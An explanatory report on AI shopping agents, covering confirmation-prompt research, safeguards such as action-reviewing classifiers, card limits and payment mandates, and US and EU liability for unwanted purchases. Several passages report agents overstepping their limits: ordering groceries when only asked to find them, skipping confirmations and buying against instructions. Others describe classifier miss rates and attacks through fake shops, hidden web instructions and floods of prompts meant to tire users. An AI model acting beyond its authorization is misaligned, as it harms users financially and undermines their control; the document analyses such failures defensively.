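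Sometimes the prompt is accurate but omits something the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, "Order one kettle from this shop for $40" could be correct in every detail, but the user would refuse if they knew the agent had ordered the same kettle from another shop ten minutes earlier. A useful prompt would mention the earlier order.

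Attackers may exploit both weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to tire people with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. For instance, a dishonest shop could trigger several trivial prompts before the one for a purchase.

### Which prompt designs help?

The best-tested remedy is to make people deal with the important part of the prompt before they can approve it. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, asked 872 people to answer as many pop-up dialogs as they could in five minutes. For the first half of that time, a line of text in the dialog held nothing useful and only the "Yes" button worked. Then the line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The researchers counted how many people did so the first time it appeared:

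| Design of the dialog | Followed the new instruction at once |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 15% |
| The line lights up, with a five-second wait | 59% |
| The line lights up, then its text appears gradually | 56% |
| The user must move the mouse across the line | 58% |
| The user must retype the line | 74% |

Roughly six in ten people shown the plain dialog never followed the instruction, even though it appeared repeatedly. Bright colors made almost no difference once people were used to them.

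In another of Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiments, people who thought they were reviewing online games met a request to install software. For some of them, the publisher's name was "Miicr0s0ft" instead of Microsoft. With a plain dialog, people installed the fake publisher's software almost as often as the real one's (61% versus 63%). When the publisher's name lit up and people had to wait five seconds, installs of the fake fell to 31%, while installs of the real one were still 60%. Making people retype the name gave similar figures but took longer. In a further experiment on permissions, extending the wait from five seconds to ten brought no clear benefit.

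*Harder to Ignore?* (2014), a follow-up study by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, measured how repetition affects these designs. With a plain dialog, the share of people who responded to a change fell to a third after heavy repetition. Some of the attention-getting designs also weakened, but two held up, both of which forced the user to interact with the text that changed.

These effects lasted through an experiment of several minutes, which is too short to predict how people will treat a purchase prompt after a year. With practice, the median time to deal with the mouse-swipe design fell from 37 seconds to under five, though it still added three or four seconds each time.

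Changing a prompt's appearance can also renew attention, but perhaps only while the design is new. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe an earlier study by Kim and Wogalter in which people became more alert when they saw a new warning design and less alert when the old one returned. Vance and colleagues' results suggest the simpler approach of giving purchase prompts a look the agent uses for nothing else.

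Asking less often should help in principle, and several developers say they want to. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core weakness, and Microsoft argued for asking people to review only uncertain or high-impact actions. But *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the five commercial agents it reviewed still rely heavily on repeated prompts. Often the only alternative was an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over. Yan's results also suggest that when people see fewer prompts, they don't automatically give the remaining ones the attention they have saved.

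Button design also influences what people approve. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, showed cookie consent dialogs to 150 university students. Those who saw a highlighted default button agreed to more uses of their data, remembered their choices less accurately and regretted them more often. A purchase prompt with a large colored "Approve" button and a small gray "Cancel" would probably have the same effect, and making the two equally prominent takes no extra work.

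For an ordinary repeat purchase, a short prompt with the seller, the items and the full total is probably enough. Slower designs are better kept for orders that are expensive or differ from what the user asked for, since people would soon resent them on routine purchases. If the total for a $40 kettle has risen to $52, the prompt could highlight the line "Warranty, $12, not requested" and delay the "Approve" button for five seconds. If a $300 television has become a $900 one, the prompt could reasonably require the user to type the new total.

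## Which safeguards work without the agent's judgment or the user's attention?

A spending limit on a payment card works even if the agent doesn't recognize a purchase and the user doesn't read the confirmation prompt, because the card issuer declines any charge above the limit. Purchase bans and classifiers that review the agent's actions rely mostly on a model's judgment. Payment mandates, which are signed records of what the user has allowed an agent to buy, protect users only at shops that check them.

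### Forbidding purchases

A developer can avoid the problem of purchase prompts by forbidding the agent to buy anything. In the August 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic had Claude ask before purchasing. The current permissions guide from Anthropic prohibits purchases regardless of the user's settings. The three modes differ in who reviews everything else:

| Mode | Who reviews ordinary actions | Purchases |
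|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | The user, action by action or through a plan | Prohibited |
| Automatically approve | A reviewing classifier | Prohibited |
| Skip all approvals | Nobody | Prohibited |

The guide doesn't explain what enforces the ban in the last mode, where "nothing checks its actions automatically". If the ban is only an instruction to Claude, it has the same weakness as a confirmation policy, because Claude still has to recognize that a click will buy something.

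Banning the agent from placing orders prevents some failures. The agent can't treat "get me a lamp" as permission to order one, and it has no reason to write a purchase prompt, which could misstate the price or which the user could approve without reading. But the user still checks out with a cart the agent filled, so a preselected warranty or 72 unwanted eggs can still end up in the order. The user also has to place every order, which for weekly groceries removes much of the point of having an agent.

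Anthropic's ban is not a guarantee. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* has a shorter list of prohibited actions that omits purchases, and it holds the user responsible for any purchases Claude makes. Anthropic has also relaxed a related rule. It blocked Claude from financial services sites during the pilot, but Claude now asks for permission before opening them.

Restricting which sites an agent can visit is more reliable, because an agent that can't open a shop's site can't buy from it. Businesses that use Claude can limit it to a list of approved sites. Google Chrome has a weaker version for everyone. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how ordinary software compares each address with a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and requires the user's confirmation before the agent opens one.

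Chrome also asks the user before it uses a saved password to sign the agent in to a site, and the model never has direct access to the password. A user who stays signed out of shops therefore gets a prompt that doesn't depend on the agent recognizing a purchase. But this prompt appears before the agent fills a cart, so it can't show a price, and it gives no protection once the agent has signed in.

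### A second model that checks each action

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that a classifier compares each action Claude proposes with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. This check is the default in Claude's newer side panel. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the blocks continue, Claude goes back to asking about every step.

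Anthropic built the same mechanism for its coding agent, Claude Code, and has described that version in more detail. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the classifier reasons through it before making the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions.

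A shopping classifier needs to see more than a click's coordinates, because they don't show what the click would buy. According to Anthropic, the check in Chrome can see the latest screenshot, so it can read a button marked "Place order", but it may miss the same things the agent does. If the total is off screen, neither model can see it in the screenshot, and a misleading page could fool both.

Anthropic measured the coding version's errors on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized:

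| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorized actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed most of the needless blocks but allowed more unauthorized actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated a vague request or an earlier approval as consent to the action. This is worrying for shopping, where consent is often the hardest part to judge. A classifier might make the same mistake as an agent that treats "add more eggs if you need to" as permission to order.

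The classifier's rules treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Applied literally, this would block "Buy me a desk lamp for under $25", because the agent chooses the lamp. A shopping version would need looser rules, which would probably let more unwanted purchases through. Anthropic's published error rates are for coding, so they don't show how often a shopping classifier would block wanted purchases or allow unwanted ones.

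Even an imperfect classifier could help a lot. Suppose an agent skips the prompt for 20 of 1,000 purchases and the classifier misses 17% of those. Only three or four would go through without confirmation, assuming the two models make mistakes independently. If pages that fool the agent also fool the classifier half the time, ten would go through.

User reports can't establish how accurate the classifier is. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of one team's coding sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is effective. But a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions has about a 10% chance of blocking at least one in a session with 26 harmless actions. All of Gusto's blocks could have been mistakes, although one engineer there found the few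 he encountered reasonable.

There is better evidence that safeguards stop attacks. In Anthropic's current browser test, 3.8% of the attacks that reached its Claude Opus 5 model succeeded without extra safeguards. None succeeded once Anthropic added the classifier and a separate scan of web content for hidden instructions. This shows that the combination is good at stopping hijacked agents, but not that it would catch a wrong total on an honest shop's page.

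Google's equivalent is the User Alignment Critic, which Google Cloud describes as part of Chrome's auto browse. It receives a description of the proposed action but not the unfiltered web page, and it vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. Parker gives no error rates. The critic might have stopped Operator from ordering eggs when Fowler had asked it only to find them. It would have been less likely to stop Comet from buying a watch at the fake Walmart shop, because the user had asked for one.

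Chrome also has a separate step for purchases, in which the agent "will try to pause" and either ask for permission or have the user finish the order. A classifier can catch a missed confirmation or block a click on a "Continue" button that the agent has misclassified as harmless. The classifier is less useful once the user has approved a purchase, even carelessly or based on a wrong price, because the approval looks like consent.

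### Limits at the card

When a shop charges a card, the issuer receives the amount and the seller's identity and decides whether to approve the payment. It can apply limits that the cardholder set earlier. Some issuers also offer virtual cards, which are extra card numbers linked to the same account, each with its own limits. The common kinds of limit stop different mistakes:

| Limit | Stops | Lets through |
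|---|---|---|
| $20 per charge | A $31.43 grocery order | Two unwanted $15 orders |
| $100 per month | Any charge that takes the month's total above $100 | Unwanted orders up to $100 |
| One seller | An order from a fake shop or a different seller | The wrong item from the right shop |
| One use | Later charges to the same number | The first charge |

These limits work the same way whether the agent didn't ask, asked too late, misstated the price or got approval from a user who wasn't reading. A card locked to Mercato would have declined the charge when Operator switched to Instacart. A card locked to the real Walmart should have declined a charge from Guardio's fake shop, although a thief could still have copied the card number.

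A spending limit blocks only purchases that exceed it, so a high limit catches very few mistakes. If a household's grocery orders range from $60 to $110, the limit per order has to be at least $110, and a charge of $31.43 for a dozen eggs passes. The user could set a new limit for each order, but that takes about as much effort as reading a prompt. Limits are therefore better at keeping losses small than at detecting unwanted purchases.

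A limit per charge works better when combined with a monthly limit. If the limits are *K* per charge and *M* per month, an agent that makes *n* unwanted orders in a month can cost the user at most the smaller of *n* × *K* and *M*. With limits of $20 per charge and $100 per month, ten unwanted orders can cost at most $100, instead of $200 with the per-charge limit alone.

The limits protect the user only if the agent pays with that card. Fowler's Instacart account already had a saved card when Operator used it, so creating a virtual card wouldn't have helped unless he had also replaced the saved one. If an account has several ways to pay and the agent's first payment fails, it may try another. The user needs to remove the other cards and any linked PayPal account or store credit.

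Virtual cards also reduce the harm from stolen card details, because a thief can do little with a number that works at only one shop or has already expired. In September 2026, a group of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

### How a payment mandate works

Card limits control how much an agent spends and where. They can't distinguish a kettle from a toaster at the same price, but a record called a payment mandate can. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for creating and checking these mandates. According to its home page, AP2 is needed because payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website.

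AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two linked mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy a particular order. The Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for it. With the user present, buying a $40 kettle works like this:

1. The agent fills the cart. The shop sends back the order with its digital signature, which shows that the order came from the shop and that nobody has altered it.
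2. The agent prepares the two mandates. Each includes a hash of the order, which is a short code that changes if any detail of the order changes.
3. A trusted screen shows the order to the user, who approves it. The screen produces the signed mandates. AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run this screen.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the user's payment details. That company checks it and releases a credential for the payment.
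5. The agent sends the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which checks that the hash matches its own order.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential is for this order and takes the payment. The agent receives a receipt for each mandate.

Ordinary code has to make these checks, even if a company uses a language model for other parts of its work.

This is a clear improvement on a prompt written by the agent. If the order includes a $12 warranty, the trusted screen should show $52, whatever the agent told the user in the chat. If someone adds the warranty after the user approves the kettle, the order no longer matches the approved hash. If the agent never asks for approval, it has no mandate to give the shop. But the user can still approve the $52 order without reading it.

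AP2 also lets a user approve limits in advance and leave the agent to find an order that fits them. *Agents of Commerce*, which describes an earlier version of the protocol with three mandates instead of two, gives the example of a user who wants a particular pair of running shoes as soon as they go on sale. The agent asks the user to authorize terms such as the maximum price, size and color.

In the current version of AP2, the signed limits include the agent's key, so another agent can't use them. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the final mandates with that key and presents them with the user's limits. The shop and the company holding the payment details then check the order against those limits. AP2 recommends that the limits expire as soon as the task allows.

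The user no longer has to be present for the purchase, but the limits the agent drafts have to be right from the start. Suppose the user wants to spend up to $150 in total on two pairs of shoes, and the agent writes "up to $150 per pair". If the user signs without noticing, every later check will enforce the wrong limit, and the order could cost $300.

An agent could also use one approval for several purchases. To prevent this, AP2 forbids the agent to present the same limits again unless the previous attempt was unsuccessful. But this rule applies to the agent, which AP2 elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. It would be safer for the companies checking the mandates to keep their own record of which ones an agent has used.

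### How other payment schemes differ

Eco, a payments company, places OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol at the checkout stage, where the agent and the shop exchange order details. AP2 belongs to the authorization stage, where the companies involved establish that the user allowed the purchase. A checkout protocol can make it easier for an agent to buy something without proving that the user wanted it.

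Visa and Mastercard build safeguards into card payments. A ministerial speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) in June describes Visa Intelligent Commerce, which lets approved agents buy within spending limits. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers and verifies agents, replaces the card number with a token, and applies the customer's controls. Registration helps identify the paying agent, but a registered agent can still choose the wrong item. A spending limit has the same strengths and weaknesses here as on a virtual card.

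### Do the records stop a purchase or only explain it?

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the AI company's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The shop may have accepted the order because the user gave the agent general access to the account weeks earlier.

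Luitel wants the shop to check each order against the user's signed limits and refuse any that break them. Luitel argues that AP2 can show the limits the user approved and what each company saw, but doesn't settle who bears the loss from a purchase the user didn't approve or how long companies must keep the records. The headline Fortune published in August 2026 goes further, saying Google's tracking is "no help" with such purchases.

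AP2's specification already requires such a check. A shop must receive a valid Checkout Mandate before completing an order, and the company holding the payment details must check the Payment Mandate before releasing a credential. In the shirt example, the user never approved a purchase, so an agent following AP2 would have no valid mandate and the order should fail. But the specification doesn't show whether shops apply these rules correctly, and the rules can't stop an order made outside the protocol.

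The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user authorized an agent. Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require records that connect across companies. Better records would help with the shirt dispute, but only a check before payment would prevent the charge.

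### Why an ordinary checkout gets around a mandate

A browser agent can buy from an ordinary shop page without a payment mandate because nobody in the transaction checks for one. On a grocery site where the user has signed in and saved a card, the agent can press "Place order" as a person would.

According to the AP2 specification, a traditional web checkout can often replace the exchange of mandates when the user is present to approve the final order. This is sensible if a person presses the checkout button, but a browser agent can press it too. An agent might even be able to approve its own order on AP2's trusted screen if that screen opened in a browser the agent controlled. Requiring a fingerprint, or approval on a separate device, would make this much harder.

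A mandate is binding only if the agent has no other way to pay. The user would have to remove the saved cards from every shop and keep the payment details with a company that releases them only in return for a valid mandate. The agent then couldn't buy from shops that don't support the protocol, which may be a serious drawback. In Europe, strong customer authentication may also stop a payment made through an ordinary checkout, unless one of the exemptions described earlier applies.

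### Two orders under a $20 limit

Suppose a user tells an agent not to spend more than $20, sets a limit of $20 per charge on the only saved card, and signs a mandate with the same limit. The agent tries to place Fowler's $31.43 grocery order. It then tries to join a trial that costs nothing for a month and $14.99 a month afterwards. Each safeguard, acting alone, would have these effects:

| Safeguard | $31.43 grocery order | $0 trial |
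|---|---|---|
| Purchase ban | Stops it if the agent recognizes the purchase | Easily missed, because the price is $0 |
| Reviewing classifier | Probably stops it if the classifier sees the total | Depends on whether it notices the future charges |
| Card limit | The issuer declines the charge | Allows the trial and every renewal |
| Mandate, at a shop that requires one | The shop and the payment company reject it | Passes if the limit covers only today's price |
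| Mandate, at an ordinary shop page | No effect | No effect |

The card limit is the most dependable protection against the grocery order, but it applies to each charge, not to the whole order. If the shop charged $13.19 for the eggs and then $18.24 for the fees and tip, both payments would go through. A monthly limit of $20 would stop the second payment.

Neither limit stops the subscription, because each monthly charge of $14.99 is below $20. A limit of $20 over the card's whole life allows the first renewal but blocks the second, because the two would total $29.98. Closing the virtual card during the free month should stop the first renewal too, but a declined payment doesn't cancel the subscription, so the user should still cancel it with the seller.

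Anthropic's list prohibits Claude from creating accounts as well as making purchases, so a trial on a new site could be prohibited even at $0. That rule wouldn't stop Claude from starting a membership such as Amazon Prime at a shop where the user already has an account.

A mandate could deal with the trial directly if it limited future charges. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, provided they specify how to check them. A rule such as "no renewals without new approval" would catch the trial while the price was still $0, as long as the shop included the renewal terms in the signed order.

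Until shops support such rules, a user who wants an agent to buy only groceries could give it a virtual card locked to one grocer, with a monthly limit close to the usual bill. The card would decline charges from other sellers, including renewals of trials the agent had joined. Charges for a delivery membership sold by the grocer could still go through.

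## Does a purchase nobody confirmed count as authorized?

In the United States, a purchase that an agent made without asking will often count as authorized because the user gave the agent access to the payment account. The rules for card payments depend heavily on who had access and less on the user's instructions. European law starts from whether the payer consented, which is probably better for the user.

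### What makes a charge unauthorized?

Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic payments from bank accounts, covers debit cards. Under its definition, a payment from a customer's account is unauthorized if another person made it without "actual authority" and the customer gained nothing from it.

Actual authority is permission that the account holder gave. Suppose Fowler's saved card had been a debit card. He had asked Operator only to find eggs, and OpenAI's policy was for Operator to ask before buying any, so he could argue that it had no authority to order them. But the definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device". The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines this in its version of the regulation as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to make transfers. If a man lends his sister a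 debit card for groceries and she also buys a television, he is liable for the television. Telling the bank that she no longer has permission protects him only from liability for later purchases.

An agent fits this rule awkwardly because it isn't a person. A court could treat the company that runs the agent as the person, and the user would lose because they gave that company the means of access. If the court instead treated the agent as a tool, the user would lose because they made the transfer themselves.

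Fowler's better argument would be that he handed over the password to a grocery service, not a card or a bank login. A bank could reply that the password is a means of access to his bank account because someone can use it to start a payment from that account. That fits the broad wording, but the exception makes most sense when customers know they are handing over a way to pay, and Fowler hadn't thought about the saved card.

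The Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards, including the one Fowler used. Under the act, a charge is unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit. Someone has apparent authority when the cardholder's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that person may use the card. A signed-in account with a saved card could give a shop that impression, but a shop that can't tell the agent from the customer has no belief about the agent.

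A cardholder owes at most $50 for an unauthorized credit card charge but has to pay an authorized one in full. Citibank's card agreement makes customers pay for purchases by people they let use the account, "even if you did not intend to be responsible for those Transactions". A contract can't increase a customer's liability for charges that federal law treats as unauthorized, so this clause doesn't settle whether an AI agent had authority to make a purchase.

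### Three kinds of dispute

A user who complains about an agent's purchase could be making any of three complaints:

| Complaint | Example | User's best argument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I never wanted to buy anything" | Fowler's eggs | The agent had no permission to order | The user had given it the login |
| "It bought the wrong thing" | A kettle with an unwanted $12 warranty | The user agreed to $40, not $52 | The shop supplied what the agent ordered |
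| "I approved it without reading" | Smith's 72 eggs, if he checked out himself | The agent's summary left something out | The user placed the order |

Only the first is mainly about authorization. If the user wanted just a kettle and the agent also bought a warranty, the bank can point out that the agent had permission to buy from that shop.

Federal law also lets credit cardholders dispute billing errors, which include goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Card networks have a similar process, called a chargeback, for goods that never arrive or don't match their description. Neither helps much here, since the shop delivered what the order listed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that the grounds for disputing a debit card payment are different. Regulation E deals mainly with errors in the transfer, not with the goods.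 For most wrong purchases, an ordinary return will probably be quicker than a dispute.

A user who approved an order without reading it has the weakest case against the bank or the shop. But if the prompt said $40 and the user paid $52, they never agreed to the other $12, however carelessly they read. Their strongest complaint is against the company whose agent wrote the prompt, because the shop may have shown the right total throughout.

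It can be hard to prove which kind of dispute it is, because the bank may not know what the user asked for. (A signed payment mandate could supply the missing evidence.)

### Can the user undo the order?

Even if the payment was authorized, the user might be able to cancel the contract with the shop. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law that nearly every US state has adopted. Under UETA, a contract can't lose its legal effect solely because someone used an electronic record to make it, as the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* explains. Software can also form a contract for its user even if nobody reviewed its actions, so a missed confirmation doesn't cancel an order by itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that the act covers shopping agents, including when they make errors.

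Section 10(2) of the act lets people out of some mistaken orders. Arizona's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, covers errors an individual makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The individual can avoid the effect of an error if the electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. They must also promptly notify the other party, return what they received and not have benefited from it.

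Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) reads this section as letting a customer reverse a mistaken purchase if the agent offered no way to prevent or correct the error. That would seem to clearly cover an agent that should have asked for confirmation but didn't. The paper recommends that providers of AI shopping agents reduce their own risk by letting customers review and correct an order before it becomes final.

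The wording doesn't support this reading well for a browser agent. When Operator bought eggs on Instacart, the "electronic agent of another person" was Instacart's checkout system, while Operator was acting for Fowler. The official comments in *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-71.3-110*, Colorado's version, suggest that the party using the electronic agent could provide a "confirmation screen" so the individual can catch an error. A shop with an ordinary review page has done that, even if the customer's own agent clicks past it.

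The error must also be the individual's, and Fowler didn't make one. A court might attribute Operator's mistake to him on the theory that people are responsible for their tools. If it did, it would presumably also attribute the click on the review page to him, which means he would have had a chance to correct the order.

Stanford Law School's reading works better if the other person is the AI company. Suppose a user types "order" instead of "find" and the company's agent buys the item without checking. The user has made an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, which gave no chance to correct it. But the user wants to undo a contract with the shop, which didn't run the agent and may not know it exists.

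Section 10(2) applies much more easily when the shop runs the agent. *Your AI can shop for you*, an October 2026 report by the Utah broadcaster KSL, describes an Amazon tool that buys a product when its price falls far enough. If a customer mistyped the target price as $300 instead of $30, and a tool like this bought the product without offering a chance to fix the mistake, the customer would have a good claim under Section 10(2). If the customer typed $30 and the tool misread it, the error would be the tool's, so the customer would need to rely on ordinary contract law about mistakes.

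### What the banks told customers in 2026

In September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks published principles for purchases by AI agents, according to *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026). The banks warned that customers may have to pay when an agent they authorized misunderstands them, KSL reported.

Banks then tried to keep agents out of their systems. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions there. JPMorgan said it would block them too. Bank of America said it would keep its limits until it had worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes.

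In November several banks answered this question in their terms. According to Inteligencia's *AI Agent Liability* (2026), citing TechCrunch, Citi now makes customers responsible for whatever an outside AI tool does with the access they give it, even if someone hacks the tool. Citi's own agents don't carry the same added liability, so a customer's risk depends partly on whose software made the mistake. PNC and Citizens introduced similar terms or warnings the same week.

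Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, which took effect on November 24, requests that arrive through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The word "may" leaves the bank some discretion, but a customer can't count on a refund.

These terms cover tools that access a customer's bank account, so they are less relevant to shopping. Operator signed in to a grocery service and used the card saved there, and a dispute about such a purchase depends more on the card agreement and the federal definitions. The terms on hacking may also be hard to enforce. If a thief steals a login from an AI company, the customer gave the thief nothing and so has a good argument that the thief's transfers are unauthorized under Regulation E.

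Banks have reasonable concerns about fraud, but they also have a commercial reason to discourage agents. According to Albu, the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that agents could move idle cash into accounts that pay interest. Paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo about $47 billion a year.

AI companies and brokers have also mostly put the risk on users. Google and Anthropic both hold users responsible for their browser agents' purchases, as described in earlier sections. The brokerage Robinhood offers accounts for AI agents, with hard spending limits and a button to shut the agent off. Its customers must accept "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

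### What would American Express cover?

American Express, which both issues cards and runs a card network, has made the most generous promise. The company's *The next generation of commerce* describes a plan to protect US cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error. The agent must be registered with American Express and must send it a record of the purchase the cardholder approved. A purchase counts as an error if it differs from that record. The cardholder must first try to return the item, and can then claim the full price and other reasonable charges.

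This would cover the kettle with the unwanted warranty if the record specified a kettle for $40. It wouldn't cover Fowler's eggs, because he never approved a purchase, so there would be no record to compare with the order. It probably wouldn't help someone who approved the wrong order without reading it, since the purchase would match the record. American Express may also reject claims based on a subjective request, such as one for the "best" headphones.

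The protection therefore applies mainly to the second kind of dispute. American Express plans to prevent the first kind instead, by letting registered agents pay only after the cardholder approves the purchase. A browser agent could get around this approval requirement by using a card saved at a shop, just as it can get around a payment mandate.

It is also unclear whether the protection has started. American Express's page describes it as a future protection, but Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November, lists it as the only current protection of its kind from a credit card provider.

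### Consent under European law

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the way they agreed with their bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent.

A user whose agent bought something without asking can argue they never consented to the payment. The bank could respond that the user had agreed to let the agent use the card, or had been grossly negligent in sharing access to it. The negligence argument fails if the bank skipped strong authentication, because the payer then bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently. A user might therefore recover the money for an unconfirmed €28 grocery order more easily in Paris than in New York.

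A user who approved the payment in their bank's app has almost certainly consented to that amount and payee, even if they didn't read the screen.

### Should the agent's developer pay?

At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. There is a good case for this when an agent skips a confirmation. The developer wrote the policy, trained the model, and can add a barrier outside it. The user can't prevent the error by paying attention, because no prompt appears.

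Covering these losses might not cost much. Suppose an agent skips 2% of confirmations, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's test of transactions, and one purchase in 20 is unwanted. In 1,000 purchases, the agent would place one unwanted order without asking. If that order cost $31.43 and the user couldn't return it, covering it would cost about three cents per purchase. False claims could raise that figure, since someone who regrets buying a kettle could pretend they had never wanted one. A developer would need good records to identify such claims.

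The argument is weaker when the agent showed the user an accurate prompt and the user approved it. Making developers pay for those purchases would encourage them to add more prompts, which could make people read each one less carefully.

### Questions still open

Courts don't appear to have ruled on whether a login to a shop with a saved card counts as an access device, or whether a developer's promise that its agent will ask first limits the agent's authority to buy. It is also unsettled whether section 10(2) can ever apply to the customer's own agent. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services attorneys expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

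Regulators haven't settled these questions either. According to Albu, officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorize an agent and who is liable for its mistakes. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, expects agents' payments to expose further gaps in the federal law behind Regulation E. NIST is working on how agents can prove their authority, but Luitel notes that NIST's proposed first effort covers agents inside organizations and leaves consumers' agents for later.

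In December, California was examining whether major banks' terms unfairly made customers bear losses from AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). If the state objects, banks may have to change those terms, but that wouldn't decide whether an agent has authority to use a card the customer saved with a shop.

For now, a user whose agent buys something without asking should revoke its access and tell the bank in writing that the agent no longer has permission to pay. With a debit card, this should at least make any later purchase by the agent easier to dispute.
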